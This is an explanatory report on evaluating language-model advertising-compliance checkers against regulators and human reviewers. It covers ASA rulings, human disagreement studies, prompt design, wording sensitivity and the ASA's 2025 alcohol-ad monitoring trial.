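Reversals were more common in 2017, when the Reviewer received 25 requests about rulings and sent nine back to the Council, which reversed five. Only people who were unhappy with a ruling had a reason to ask for a review, so this one-in-five rate can't be applied to all rulings. The previous Reviewer, Sir Hayden Phillips, thought the recent fall in requests might be partly due to better rulings and partly to the ASA choosing its investigations more selectively.

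The count of reversals also leaves out rulings whose reasons changed but whose verdict didn't. The Council upheld a complaint about an ad for a food supplement from the company Zoe, which used the words "No ultra-processed pills". Childs found that the ruling didn't properly explain how the ad would mislead people, and the Council investigated again and reached the same verdict with fuller reasons. A checker scored only on its verdict would get the same mark against either version, but its mark might differ if its explanation were scored.

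In another case, the ASA changed its finding on one issue. In January 2024, it banned a Calvin Klein poster of the singer FKA twigs, partly because it considered that the poster presented her as a stereotypical sexual object. It published a revised ruling on 6 March (Osborne Clarke, 2024). According to the ASA's *Revised Calvin Klein ruling*, the Council now thought she appeared "confident and in control", but still considered the image too overtly sexual for a poster that anyone could see. The ban stayed in place, but the finding on objectification changed from breach to no breach, so the correct answer to a test item on that issue would have changed too.

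The ASA said it had revisited the ruling because its reasoning about the three posters in the campaign was inconsistent, not because of public criticism. It also said that deciding whether an ad misleads is "typically a more objective process", while on harm and offence "reasonable minds can and do differ". A tester should therefore expect human agreement to vary by type of rule, and measure it separately for each.

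### Second opinions from outside

New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority has a separate Appeals Board. *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand* (Sing, Mackay and colleagues, 2020) examined 16 complaints about advertising for unhealthy food from 2017 to 2019. The Complaints Board upheld five at least in part. Two of those decisions went to appeal, and the Appeals Board overturned both.

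One of the two appeals was about a bus shelter ad that showed a schoolboy and a small packet of Tiny Teddy biscuits in a lunchbox. The Complaints Board upheld the complaint, but the Appeals Board decided that the ad was aimed at parents who buy the biscuits, not at the children who eat them. The boards differed over what it means to target children, though nobody disputed what the picture showed. Two appeals are far too few to give a reversal rate, and losing parties chose which cases to appeal, but these cases show that a second panel can reach a different result when it considers a case afresh.

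UK academics have applied part of the CAP Code themselves. In *E-Cigarette Advertising in the UK* (Stead, Ford and colleagues, 2021), two researchers independently assessed each of 130 ads from 2019 against the e-cigarette rules. They could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". They were never unsure whether an ad used health professionals to endorse the product, but for 25% of the ads they were unsure whether the ad might encourage non-smokers to take up e-cigarettes.

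The trained researchers were unsure about 34% of the ads under the rule against showing people who "are, or seem to be, under 25", which closely resembles the gambling rule in the Midnite case. Some people in the ads could have been either under or over 25. Other ads showed only a hand or an arm, or used drawings. If trained researchers can't give a firm answer for a third of the ads, a model that always answers "breach" or "no breach" with complete confidence is probably overconfident.

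Even a rule that looked definite was hard to apply. Ads must state clearly if the product contains nicotine, and 31 of the 130 had no such statement. Stead and colleagues considered only six of the 31 to be clear breaches. Most of the others advertised devices or liquids that people can use with or without nicotine, or promoted a brand or shop without showing a particular product. The researchers couldn't tell from the Code or its guidance whether these ads needed the statement, so they asked the ASA for help with interpretation.

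The study doesn't report how often the two researchers disagreed. They settled their differences by discussion, and the paper says that coding every ad twice made reliability calculations unnecessary. Coding twice probably improved the final labels, but a tester needs the labels from before the discussion to judge how hard the task is.

Australia's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Board, received 11 complaints about nine alcohol ads between May 1998 and April 1999 and found no breach in any of them. Jones and Donovan (2002), in *Self-regulation of alcohol advertising*, asked eight marketing academics to judge the same ads against the same codes without knowing the Board's decisions. A majority of the academics found a breach in seven of the nine ads, and a majority of a group of advertising students found a breach in all nine.

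A later study found a similar gap after the alcohol code was revised. In *How effective is the revised regulatory code for alcohol advertising in Australia?* (Jones, Hall and Munro, 2008), independent experts assessed the ads behind 14 complaints from 2004 and 2005. Most of the experts found a breach in eight cases, and there was no majority either way in the other six. The Board upheld none of the complaints, and the panel that applies the alcohol industry's own code upheld one.

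Kappa is uninformative for the Board's results because it is exactly zero whenever one side gives the same verdict every time, whether the other side agrees on one ad or on eight. The counts are more useful, and a gap of seven ads out of nine is large. Jones and Donovan suggest that the Board may have lacked objectivity or expertise. The academics may also have applied a lower threshold for a breach, especially as they were looking for a breach of any clause in two codes, which gave them many chances to find one. With nine ads, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

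The Australian figures with the widest gap between assessors are also the hardest to interpret. In 2012, public health groups set up the Alcohol Advertising Review Board as an alternative to the industry's panel. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* (Martino, Miller and colleagues, 2017) reports that the board upheld 68% of complaints in its first year, while the industry scheme upheld 7%. Pierce, Stafford and Daube (2017), who helped to develop the board, give figures for about four years in *Developing an alternative alcohol advertising complaint review system*. The board upheld complaints at least in part in 483 of its 509 decisions (95%), compared with 26 of 128 (20%) for the industry scheme.

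The two panels received different complaints and applied different codes, so these percentages don't measure disagreement about the same ads. The health groups' code restricted where alcohol ads could appear and the industry's code mostly didn't, so an ad on a bus could break the health groups' code but be outside the scope of the industry's. The panels' members differed too. The health groups barred anyone with alcohol industry funding, and had founded their board to show that self-regulation was too weak. To find out how much the members affected the decisions, someone would have to give both panels the same ads and code.

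### Why assessors disagree

Some disagreement is noise. An assessor might be tired, miss some small print, or judge an ad more harshly because the previous one was so mild, and might give a different answer a week later. A tester can estimate this noise by giving people some of the same ads again after a few weeks. Rulings can't be used to estimate it, because the Council normally decides a case only once. A panel of twelve should be less noisy than one person, but a close case can still depend on who attends. Australia's current regulator, Ad Standards (not the Irish body of the same name), acknowledges in its *Community Perceptions Research* (2021) that its panel's decisions "can often come down to a vote".

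Other disagreements persist however carefully people work, because they read the rule differently, as the New Zealand boards did over the lunchbox ad. To detect these disagreements, a tester can ask assessors to write down what they took the rule to require, then give everyone the regulator's guidance and see how many verdicts change. If the guidance resolves the disagreement, the tester should give it to the model too, and can then fairly expect the model to follow the regulator's reading.

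Reading the rule can change people's answers. In the Ad Standards survey, about 1,000 people judged each ad before and after reading the relevant section of the code. The share who found a television ad for LTD Rentals unacceptable rose from 29% to 43% after they read the section on discrimination. Human assessors who work from memory or general impressions are therefore not a fair comparison for a model that has the code in its prompt.

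Assessors can also disagree because their institutions have different interests. An industry-funded body has reasons to avoid finding too many breaches, while a campaign group has reasons to find them. Even when both act in good faith, these interests can affect how much doubt their members will tolerate before calling an ad a breach. A sign of this is that one group is stricter than another across many unrelated rules, even when both have the same guidance. The Australian alcohol studies are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. More guidance won't remove this kind of disagreement, so the tester has to choose whose verdicts the model should match and report that choice with the results.

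### Setting a human benchmark

A useful benchmark needs several people to judge the same items as the model, without knowing the ruling or discussing the items beforehand. Five is a practical number because five assessors always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, and their votes show whether the verdict was unanimous or split 3–2. Each assessor should receive exactly what the model receives and have the same option to answer "needs evidence".

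Assessors should judge each ad without knowing the ruling, but anyone who works in British advertising probably remembers the Calvin Klein case. Assessors should therefore say when they recognise an ad, and the tester should leave out that assessor's verdict on it.

The choice of assessors also matters. Two-thirds of the ASA Council have no background in advertising, so a group of only advertising lawyers would be a poor match for it. The Advertising Standards Bureau's *Community standards research* found that women were more likely than men to consider each of 13 ads unacceptable, so a group of five men might be noticeably more lenient than a mixed one.

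The tester can then compare each assessor with the Council, and the model with the Council, on the same items. Suppose that on 100 items, half of them breaches, the five assessors agree with the Council 71, 76, 79, 82 and 85 times, and the model agrees 80 times, which is within the human range. Reporting only the human average, about 79, would hide that one assessor did clearly better than the model and another much worse. A strict assessor and a lenient one can also have the same total, which is another reason to report agreement on breaches and on compliant ads separately.

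The majority verdict of the five assessors is a tougher standard than a typical assessor's verdict, because some individual mistakes cancel out. A model can match the average assessor and still do worse than the group. Testers should report both comparisons, particularly if the model would replace a panel rather than one reviewer.

It also matters which items the model disagrees with the Council on. If all five assessors agreed with the Council, the disagreement is strong evidence that the model made a mistake. If the assessors split 3–2, it is weak evidence. If all five disagreed with the Council, the tester should check the item before deciding who was wrong, because the Council may have seen evidence that the assessors and the model did not.

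## Choosing what to tell the model

An experienced assessor already knows the Code, the guidance and many past rulings. A compliance checker has only what it learned in training and what the tester puts in its prompt, the text it receives along with the ad. Testers can include five main kinds of material, and the under-25 gambling rule provides an example of each.

| Ingredient | Example for a gambling ad | What it is meant to supply |
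|---|---|---|
| Rule titles only | "CAP Code, section 16, Gambling" | A pointer to rules the model may remember from training |
| Full rules | The text of rule 16.3.14 | The exact test, in the version that applied |
| Explanatory notes | The ASA's advice page on featuring under-25s | How the regulator understands the rule's terms |
| Past rulings | The decisions on Luis Suárez and freebetsdotcom | Where the regulator has drawn the line in real cases |
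| Instruction on interpretation | Rule 1.2, on the spirit and the letter | What to do when wording and purpose differ |

Giving the model only the titles is a useful baseline because it shows how well the model does from memory. The other material should add information, but it can also make the model's judgments worse. Long notes may distract the model from the rule that matters, and past rulings may mislead it about how common breaches are, since five ASA rulings picked at random will probably include no compliant ad.

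### How much the legal text helps

The closest test of these choices on real advertising is *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025). It asked three small models whether Instagram posts by Dutch influencers were advertisements. One co-author, Tjomme Dooper, works at Stichting Reclame Code, the Dutch advertising regulator. This question is narrower than whether a post breaks a code, but answering it is the first step in catching influencers who hide their sponsorship, and the Dutch code defines what counts as an advertisement.

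The dataset had 1,143 posts in English. In 592 of them the influencer had disclosed the advertising properly, and the researchers removed labels such as "#ad" before showing them to the models. Experts sorted the other 551 into 127 hidden ads and 424 ordinary posts. Two experts labelled each post, and a third settled the difficult ones. The first two agreed on 92.64% of the posts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. These figures exclude the 10.34% of posts that the experts marked as uncertain, so agreement on the whole set would have been lower.

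Each model worked with three levels of legal text: the names of the two relevant codes, their full text, or the full text with the regulator's explanatory notes. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows the two better models. Its last column gives the share of the 127 hidden ads that each one identified.

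| Model | Legal text | F1, all posts | F1, 95 ambiguous posts | Hidden ads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Names only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 91% |
| | Rules | 0.93 | 0.80 | 93% |
| | Rules and notes | 0.92 | 0.80 | 91% |
| GPT-5 nano | Names only | 0.92 | 0.80 | 87% |
| | Rules | 0.91 | 0.73 | 79% |
| | Rules and notes | 0.90 | 0.68 | 76% |

An F1 of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because ads made up 63% of the set and calling every post an ad would have scored 0.77. A simple statistical program using only which words and word pairs appeared in a post scored 0.88. The third model, GPT-4.1 nano, did slightly worse than that program at every level. On the 95 posts where the first two experts had disagreed or been unsure, both of the better models lost at least 12 points of F1, though the program fell much further, to 0.57.

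More legal text made almost no difference to Gemini's answers, but it led GPT-5 nano to label fewer posts as ads. With the rules and notes, GPT-5 nano missed about 14 more hidden ads than with the names alone, and wrongly flagged about eight fewer ordinary posts. One possible reason is that the Dutch definition has several conditions, and some, such as a relationship between the influencer and the advertiser, can't be confirmed from a caption. A model that applies the definition strictly may answer "no" when it lacks that proof. The study didn't test this explanation.

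Some features of the design limit what these scores can show. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the answers, and published a single score for each combination. Gemini's one-point differences could easily be chance, though GPT-5 nano's fall on hidden ads is harder to explain that way. The base prompt also described the posts as "likely to be undisclosed ads". That probably pushed the models towards answering "ad" at all three levels, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between levels.

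### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Gui and colleagues also had two legally trained research assistants read the models' explanations for 60 of the posts, rate how helpful each explanation was, and mark seven kinds of error. In the two right-hand columns, the first figure is for Gemini and the second for GPT-5 nano.

| Error in the explanation | All explanations | Names only | Rules and notes |
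|---|---|---|---|
| Cites no rule | 28.57% | 81% / 79% | 3% / 1% |
| Cites rules unclearly | 20.71% | 26% / 36% | 4% / 31% |
| Misinterprets a rule | 8.57% | 17% / 3% | 7% / 7% |
| Misses or imagines a sign of advertising | 7.38% | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% |
| Invents a rule | 2.62% | 6% / 7% | 0% / 1% |
| Invents something about the post | 2.38% | 3% / 1% | 1% / 0% |
| Argues for one verdict and gives the other | 0.24% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

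The legal text improved the explanations. Average helpfulness was 3.3 out of 5 with the names alone, and rose to 4.4 for Gemini and 4.1 for GPT-5 nano with the rules and notes. Much of the improvement was in citation, which isn't surprising, since a model given only a code's title has no article to cite. Gemini misinterpreted the rules less often, but GPT-5 nano did so more often, perhaps because a model that cites more rules has more chances to get one wrong.

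The figures for the rarer errors call for caution. On posts that both assistants read, they gave the same error labels 89.29% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37, almost the same as for Ann and Ben's invented verdicts. The abstract also reports a 28.57% rate of mistaken signs of advertising for hidden ads, but that is six out of 21 explanations from one combination, Gemini with the rules but no notes. The average for hidden ads across all six combinations of model and legal text was about 10%.

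A senior legal scholar on the team then closely examined four explanations, all from prompts with the full rules and notes, and compared them to the work of a "rather poorly performing first-year law student". The explanations mentioned the article that defines advertising but didn't work through its conditions, and some cited articles irrelevant to the question.

Gui and colleagues suggest that the models recognise promotional language, which is common in their training data, and don't really apply the code. The word-counting program is good evidence for the first claim. It had no legal text and still scored 0.88, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of the ads in this set.

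The second half is less secure. A model that receives only a code's name may remember some of what the code says, so the "names only" results don't show what a model does without the law. GPT-5 nano's answers also changed when it had the text, so it didn't ignore the text entirely. Most people can tell an ad from a holiday photo without reading a code, so the task gave the models little need for one. But nobody could work out from an ad's style that a 24-year-old may not feature in gambling advertising, or that a rule on less healthy food took effect in January 2026. The full text may matter much more for rules like these, and the Dutch study tested none of them.

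Court cases provide a more direct check on whether a model's stated reason is its real one. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) changes the legal authority given to a model and checks whether the reasoning and verdict change with it. In one set of tests, five small models engaged with the authority on the surface of their reasoning in 70% to 100% of cases. After settling on a verdict, they returned to the authority in 3% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the cited rule determined the verdict.

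### Guides and past rulings

Small models might fail to benefit from legal guidance only because they are small. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. They gave it the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the court had found a violation. One prompt gave no guidance on how to reason, another gave a legal expert's step-by-step method, and a third used the court's official guide, from which the model first had to work out its own method. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's.

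| Guidance | Comprehensiveness of reasoning, out of 5 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Official guide | 4.22 | 77% |

As in the Dutch study, guidance improved the reasoning but not the verdicts. But with only 22 cases, the five-point difference in agreement comes from a single case, and the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm. A checker that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. The experiment gives good reason not to treat a well-organised explanation as a sign of a correct verdict, but it doesn't settle whether guidance helps.

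There is less evidence on past rulings, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much rulings on ads improve a current model's accuracy. In principle, they should help most with open-ended rules, because a list of ads that the ASA considered irresponsible shows more about where the line is than the word "irresponsible" does. Older work summarised in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for using examples. In that work, an early OpenAI model overestimated how far people would agree about the meaning of insurance policies, and a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

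A model may also use precedent differently from a person. *Judge AI* (2026) gave one of OpenAI's GPT models an appeal against a conviction that earlier researchers had put to judges and law students. GPT's explanations mentioned precedent and statute more often than those of either group. Policy, meaning the law's wider aims and effects, was mentioned by 16% of the judges and 63% of the students, but never by GPT. Stated reasons are an imperfect guide to how people decide too, as the judges seemed to be influenced by sympathy for the defendant but avoided mentioning it. Still, a tester who adds past rulings to a prompt should check whether the model uses them to understand a rule's purpose or just looks for the ruling with the most similar facts.

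### Telling the model how to interpret a rule

Two models can judge the same ad differently under the same rule because one interprets the rule more broadly. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often this happens. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, such as "minimize existential risks for humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule.

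For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, on equal treatment and on acting solely for humanity's benefit, the figure was more than 85%. These rules are vaguer than most of the CAP Code, so the rates would probably be lower for advertising, although the Code's term "socially responsible" is not much more precise than some of them.

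The researchers also tested whether each model reads rules narrowly or broadly by default. They asked for one verdict with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, one with an instruction to read it broadly, and one with no instruction. Where the narrow and broad verdicts differed, they checked which one matched the verdict given with no instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, though most read a few rules narrowly, including a rule against being "harmful or offensive" to non-western traditions.

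A default of reading prohibitions broadly might suit a code that applies in the spirit as well as the letter. In the freebetsdotcom case, a narrow reader would have stopped at the fact that the service wasn't itself gambling. But reading every prohibition broadly produces more false alarms, and the strength of the default varied by model. A tester who gives no instruction therefore accepts the model's default interpretation without knowing how broad it is.

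He and colleagues tried two remedies, and measured both by entropy, a measure of disagreement. If a share p of the verdicts is "complies", then:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

One remedy was to give all five models the same instruction on how to interpret the rules, chosen from 12 that were based on legal principles. The team tried this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction, so instructions usually helped. Many of the 12 reduced disagreement about the rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on humanity's benefit.

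The other remedy was to have a model rewrite the rules. Here, one model applied all 12 instructions in turn to stand in for 12 different readers. Average entropy for five troublesome rules fell from a range of 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Seven people checked the new versions, and for each of the five rules, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

One of the rewrites made a rule clearer but also changed what it required. The old version required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while the new one required it only not to "promote or condone" them. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it broke the old rule, but it plainly complies with the new one. Some of the gain in agreement presumably came from dropping a requirement that hardly any reply could meet.

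Someone testing a checker against the CAP Code can't use that remedy, because a checker that applies a clearer rule is applying a different code. Giving every model the same instruction on interpretation is easier to justify, since rule 1.2 already supplies one. But models that agree with each other may still disagree with a regulator. If five models all read a rule narrowly, the entropy of their answers would be zero, and they could all be wrong about freebetsdotcom.

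### Asking the same question in other words

The wording of the question can change a verdict even when the rule and the facts stay the same. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short scenarios about insurance. In one, a contractor has cover for "landscaping" and installs a trampoline on which a child is later hurt. The models had to decide whether ordinary English speakers would understand the policy to cover the contractor. The researchers worded each question in nine ways. They reversed "yes or no", asked whether he was "not covered", asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered options A and B.

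Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios under nine wordings, and only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario got the same verdict every time. Asking Llama 70B whether it agreed that someone was "not covered", instead of "covered", shifted the share of scenarios it judged to be covered by about 45 percentage points. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but it gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only five scenarios. Some of the wordings are hard for people too, especially "do you disagree" followed by a negative. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent on only a third of the items.

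GPT-4 also came closest to human judgement. With the best wording and a cut-off chosen using the human answers, it matched the majority of people on 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Under the basic wording, three smaller models were perfectly consistent but useless, because they gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios.

All of these models are now old, and many had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, which found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but that its verdicts still didn't closely track people's.

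Other recent results are mixed. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* gave three frontier models legal questions written by experts, then the same questions worded as a calm or a distressed member of the public might ask them. The rewording barely affected some models but significantly affected others. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning. They got fewer than 70% of the answers right, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments strongly influenced them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" in a policy changed the verdict of Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, from unsafe to safe.

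A single changed answer is weak evidence that a prompt edit mattered, because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on who was at fault in everyday conflicts. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, but repeat runs without any edit changed 8.3%, so the edits had no visible effect beyond noise. A different system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. For a compliance checker, where the advertising code is placed and whether the explanation comes before the verdict may therefore matter more than minor wording.

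### Testing one ingredient at a time

The tester can start with one prompt and change one part of it, keeping the cases, question, answer format, model version and settings the same. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) follows this approach with GPT-5.2, adding either a set of reasoning steps or worked examples to an otherwise similar task. By contrast, Raina and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort for the official guide than for the other prompts, so they couldn't be sure how much of any difference came from the guide.

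Each prompt then needs several runs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4 answered only seven of 11 insurance questions correctly on a low-effort setting. When the experiment was repeated with better logging, the model got all 11 right, and the paper withdrew the claim. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used a sounder method, running every version of a medical case ten times on each of three frontier models. It took the majority verdict from repeat runs of the original case as the baseline and measured the flip rate as the share of runs that departed from it.

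Testers should report how often a model's verdicts change, as well as how accurate they are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticises earlier research on legal interpretation for measuring how widely a model's answers vary but not how often the final verdict changes, which is what matters to the parties. The invented results below, for the majority verdicts on 100 ads, show how accuracy can hide these changes.

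| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that flip | To the regulator's verdict | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; same prompt again | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rules reworded, same meaning | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanatory notes added | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Past rulings added | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Rewording the rules has little more effect than rerunning the same prompt. Adding the notes produces four more correct verdicts. Adding the past rulings leaves accuracy unchanged but changes the verdicts on 12 ads. The tester should look at those ads before deciding whether to include the rulings.

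A model's verdict should flip when a change to the rule changes whether the ad complies. For example, if the tester lowers the age limit in the gambling rule from 25 to 18, an ad featuring a 24-year-old footballer no longer breaks it. A model that still answers "breach" is relying on its memory or on the look of the ad. This is a better test of whether a model applies the law than the Dutch study's comparison of prompts with more and less legal text. The test also needs a version of the rule that is reworded but keeps its meaning, because otherwise the model might flip its verdict in response to any edit. *LexFlip* (2026), which changes the French for "must" to "may" in legal texts, acknowledges that it lacks this control.

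Materials added to the prompt can also overlap. For example, explanatory notes may help on their own but add nothing once the prompt includes past rulings on the same point. After adding materials one by one, the tester should therefore remove each in turn from the complete prompt and see how the results change. The tester should run all these comparisons on the development cases, not the final test set.

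Finally, someone has to read the explanations behind a sample of the correct verdicts and compare them with the deciding fact recorded for each item. In the Utility Warehouse case, for example, a checker could match the ASA's verdict on the unclear restriction but give a reason the ASA rejected, that the plan isn't really unlimited. Another model is a doubtful substitute for a human reader, because Raina and colleagues found that three leading models rated legal reasoning consistently but agreed only weakly with the law students.

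## Scoring models against regulators and trained reviewers

The fullest published comparison between a language model and an advertising regulator is the ASA's *Pulse Report* (October 2025). In early 2025 the ASA collected nearly 6,000 alcohol ads, had a model check them against a whole section of the CAP Code, and asked its staff to review the results. Other researchers have compared models with dieticians, research assistants and, in one case, labels taken from ASA rulings.

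### The ASA's alcohol trial

The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system gathered a month of paid ads from search, display and social media. The ads promoted alcoholic drinks, alcohol-free alternatives, and venues or events where people drink. The ASA had already used AI to look for specific known problems, but this was its first attempt to check a large number of ads against an entire section of the Code, Section 18 on alcohol.

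The report describes the model only as "state-of-the-art". The model received each ad's words and images, and its prompt contained the Section 18 rules, examples from past alcohol rulings, and principles that ASA experts use to assess similar ads. It flagged ads as more likely to break the rules and gave a reason for each flag. Staff with expertise in alcohol advertising then reviewed every flagged ad, and the ASA checked a sample of unflagged ads to estimate how many problems the model had missed.

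Precision was about 40%, so staff saw a possible breach in about four of every ten ads the model flagged. Recall was about 65%, so the model found roughly two-thirds of the ads with possible issues.

For drinks above 0.5% alcohol by volume, the ASA estimated that 96% of ads very likely complied, 2% very likely did not, and 2% were borderline, each give or take a percentage point. In its news announcement, the ASA gave a slightly different split, with 1% needing further review. The likely breaches mostly involved irresponsible drinking, often in ads for venues, but some involved health claims or content that would appeal to children. In one ad, which the ASA recreated to hide the advertiser's identity, the model flagged the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline" as an unauthorised health claim, and staff agreed.

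Ads for alcohol-free drinks did much worse. About 48% had potential problems, nearly all because they didn't clearly state the drink's alcohol by volume, as rule 18.19 requires. That information matters to people who want to avoid even 0.5% alcohol.

The ASA called the model "far from perfect" but thought reviewing its flags was a worthwhile use of staff time, because people would struggle to find these ads by hand in such a large collection. It also reported that the model had "very strong results" on the more definitive rules but more difficulty with rules that need contextual judgement. The ASA didn't publish figures for each rule, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

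### What the error rates mean for a regulator

The ASA reported the model's error rates but not the underlying counts. The table below is an illustration, not the trial's data. It applies the trial's precision and recall to 6,000 ads, assuming that 4% have possible issues.

| | Staff: possible issue | Staff: no issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: flagged | 156 | 234 | 390 |
| Model: not flagged | 84 | 5,526 | 5,610 |
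| Total | 240 | 5,760 | 6,000 |

The model and the staff agree on 94.7% of the ads. A useless checker that passed every ad would have higher raw agreement, at 96%. The model scores higher on kappa, at about 0.47 against zero for the checker that passes everything. However, a regulator can't tell from a kappa of 0.47 whether the errors are mostly misses or false flags. The model's kappa would be more informative next to the kappa for two staff members who had judged the same ads independently, but the ASA hasn't published that figure.

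A regulator can use precision to estimate how much staff time the flags will use. In the table, staff read 390 flagged ads to find 156 with possible issues. They would have found about 16 in 390 ads picked at random, so reading the flagged ads is about ten times as productive, even though most of the flags are wrong.

Recall measures the share of problem ads that the regulator catches. The 84 it missed are scattered among 5,610 unflagged ads, or about one in 67. These misses may not matter much if the aim is to find some advertisers to pursue, but they matter more for measuring how well an industry complies, because counting only the confirmed flags would give a problem rate of 2.6% instead of 4%. The ASA needed its sample of unflagged ads to correct for this, and the recall figure is only as reliable as that sample.

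The table also gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.1%, or 234 of the 5,760 ads without issues. A checker's precision at that rate depends on how common problem ads are. Among alcohol-free ads, 48% of which had potential problems, a checker with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 94%. But a follow-up to the ASA's 2023 rulings on airlines' environmental claims found only five clearly non-compliant ads among about 140,000, according to the ASA's briefing note on its monitoring system. In that collection, the same checker would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about 5,700 others.

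For the same reason, the mix of ads in the alcohol trial makes its headline figures harder to interpret. The ASA doesn't say how many of the 6,000 ads were for alcohol-free drinks, or whether the precision and recall figures include them. If there were 300, at a 48% problem rate, 144 of them would be problem ads, compared with 228 of the other 5,700. A missing alcohol percentage is fairly easy to spot, so these ads could have raised both precision and recall, and the model's results on ordinary alcohol ads might have been noticeably worse than the table's figures.

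### Whose judgement the model had to match

The staff who reviewed the flagged ads knew the model had flagged them. They may also have seen its reasons, since the ASA's experts normally receive explanations of the potential issues along with the ads, according to its briefing note. Someone who has just read that a cartoon might appeal to children is more likely to see a problem with it, which would raise precision. The ASA could have avoided this by mixing flagged and unflagged ads and not telling the reviewers which were which.

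The trial also compared the model with staff opinion, not with rulings by the ASA Council. Nobody asked the advertisers for evidence, and the Utility Warehouse case shows that an advertiser's evidence can reverse a reasonable first impression. Staff were looking for "possible" breaches, which seems to include borderline ads as well as clear ones. Probably fewer than 40% of the flags, therefore, would have led to an upheld ruling.

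Some of the false flags could be harmless breaches of a rule's wording that staff saw no reason to pursue. The ASA is exploring improvements, including weighting the model's results by likely harm, reach or impact. Weighting would help staff decide what to read first, but it would make the flags a worse test of whether the model can recognise a breach.

The model is also more than a year behind current ones, since the ASA published the results in October 2025. The ASA was already planning to try newer models, give the model its advice pages, and link ads from the same campaign. The trial is good evidence that a fairly basic checker could help a regulator in 2025, but weak evidence of how often a current checker makes mistakes.

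### Comparing models with dieticians and the public

The trial did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with each other. Gitu, Cerina and colleagues (2026) measured this for a simpler task in *Evaluating AI models for food and alcohol advertisement classification against human benchmarks*. They collected 1,000 Facebook ads by major Belgian brands from July 2023 to July 2024. Four models labelled the ads: GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Pixtral and Gemma 3, all now well behind the best available. About 600 members of the public also labelled the ads, three per ad, and three dieticians independently labelled 400 of them.

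The questions were about what an ad contained, not whether it broke a rule. The models and people agreed almost perfectly on whether an ad showed alcohol. Agreement on the target group (children, adolescents or adults) was usually between 75% and 90%. Agreement on the type of advertiser was only 50% to 70%, even between dieticians. On each question, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

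Matching people's answers is less impressive when those people disagree with each other. For questions with several possible answers, such as which marketing strategies an ad used, GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus fell within the dieticians' range in at least 95% of resampled datasets. But that range was wide and easy to fall within, since two of the dieticians had an agreement score as low as 0.04 on marketing strategies, where 1 would be perfect. The dieticians were recent nutrition graduates with no particular expertise in marketing, so Gitu and colleagues used the public's majority view as the reference for those questions.

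The models also consistently chose "none" too rarely, whether the question was about special offers, marketing strategies or types of food. Gemma, for instance, chose "none" for marketing strategies 14 percentage points less often than the public did. Gemma and Qwen each selected the promotion of events 17 points too often.

The way the researchers asked the questions may be part of the explanation. They asked a separate yes-or-no question about each possible label, so a model could reach "none" only by answering "no" every time. With ten labels, a model that wrongly answers "yes" to 3% of such questions will find at least one non-existent feature in about 26% of ads, if its errors are independent.

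An advertising code creates the same problem because it contains many rules. The Section 18 rules for ordinary alcoholic drinks run from 18.1 to 18.17. A checker that wrongly reported a breach in one of every 400 rule checks would wrongly flag about 4% of compliant ads, again assuming independent errors. That is close to the false-alarm rate in the illustrative table, so a model can be very reliable on each rule and still produce more false flags than correct ones.

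However, three of the four models under-reported characters, such as brand mascots, with rates 6 to 11 points below the public's. This gap is worrying in a compliance checker because characters are one of the main ways an ad can appeal to children. A checker could flag too many ads overall and still miss the ones a particular rule is meant to stop.

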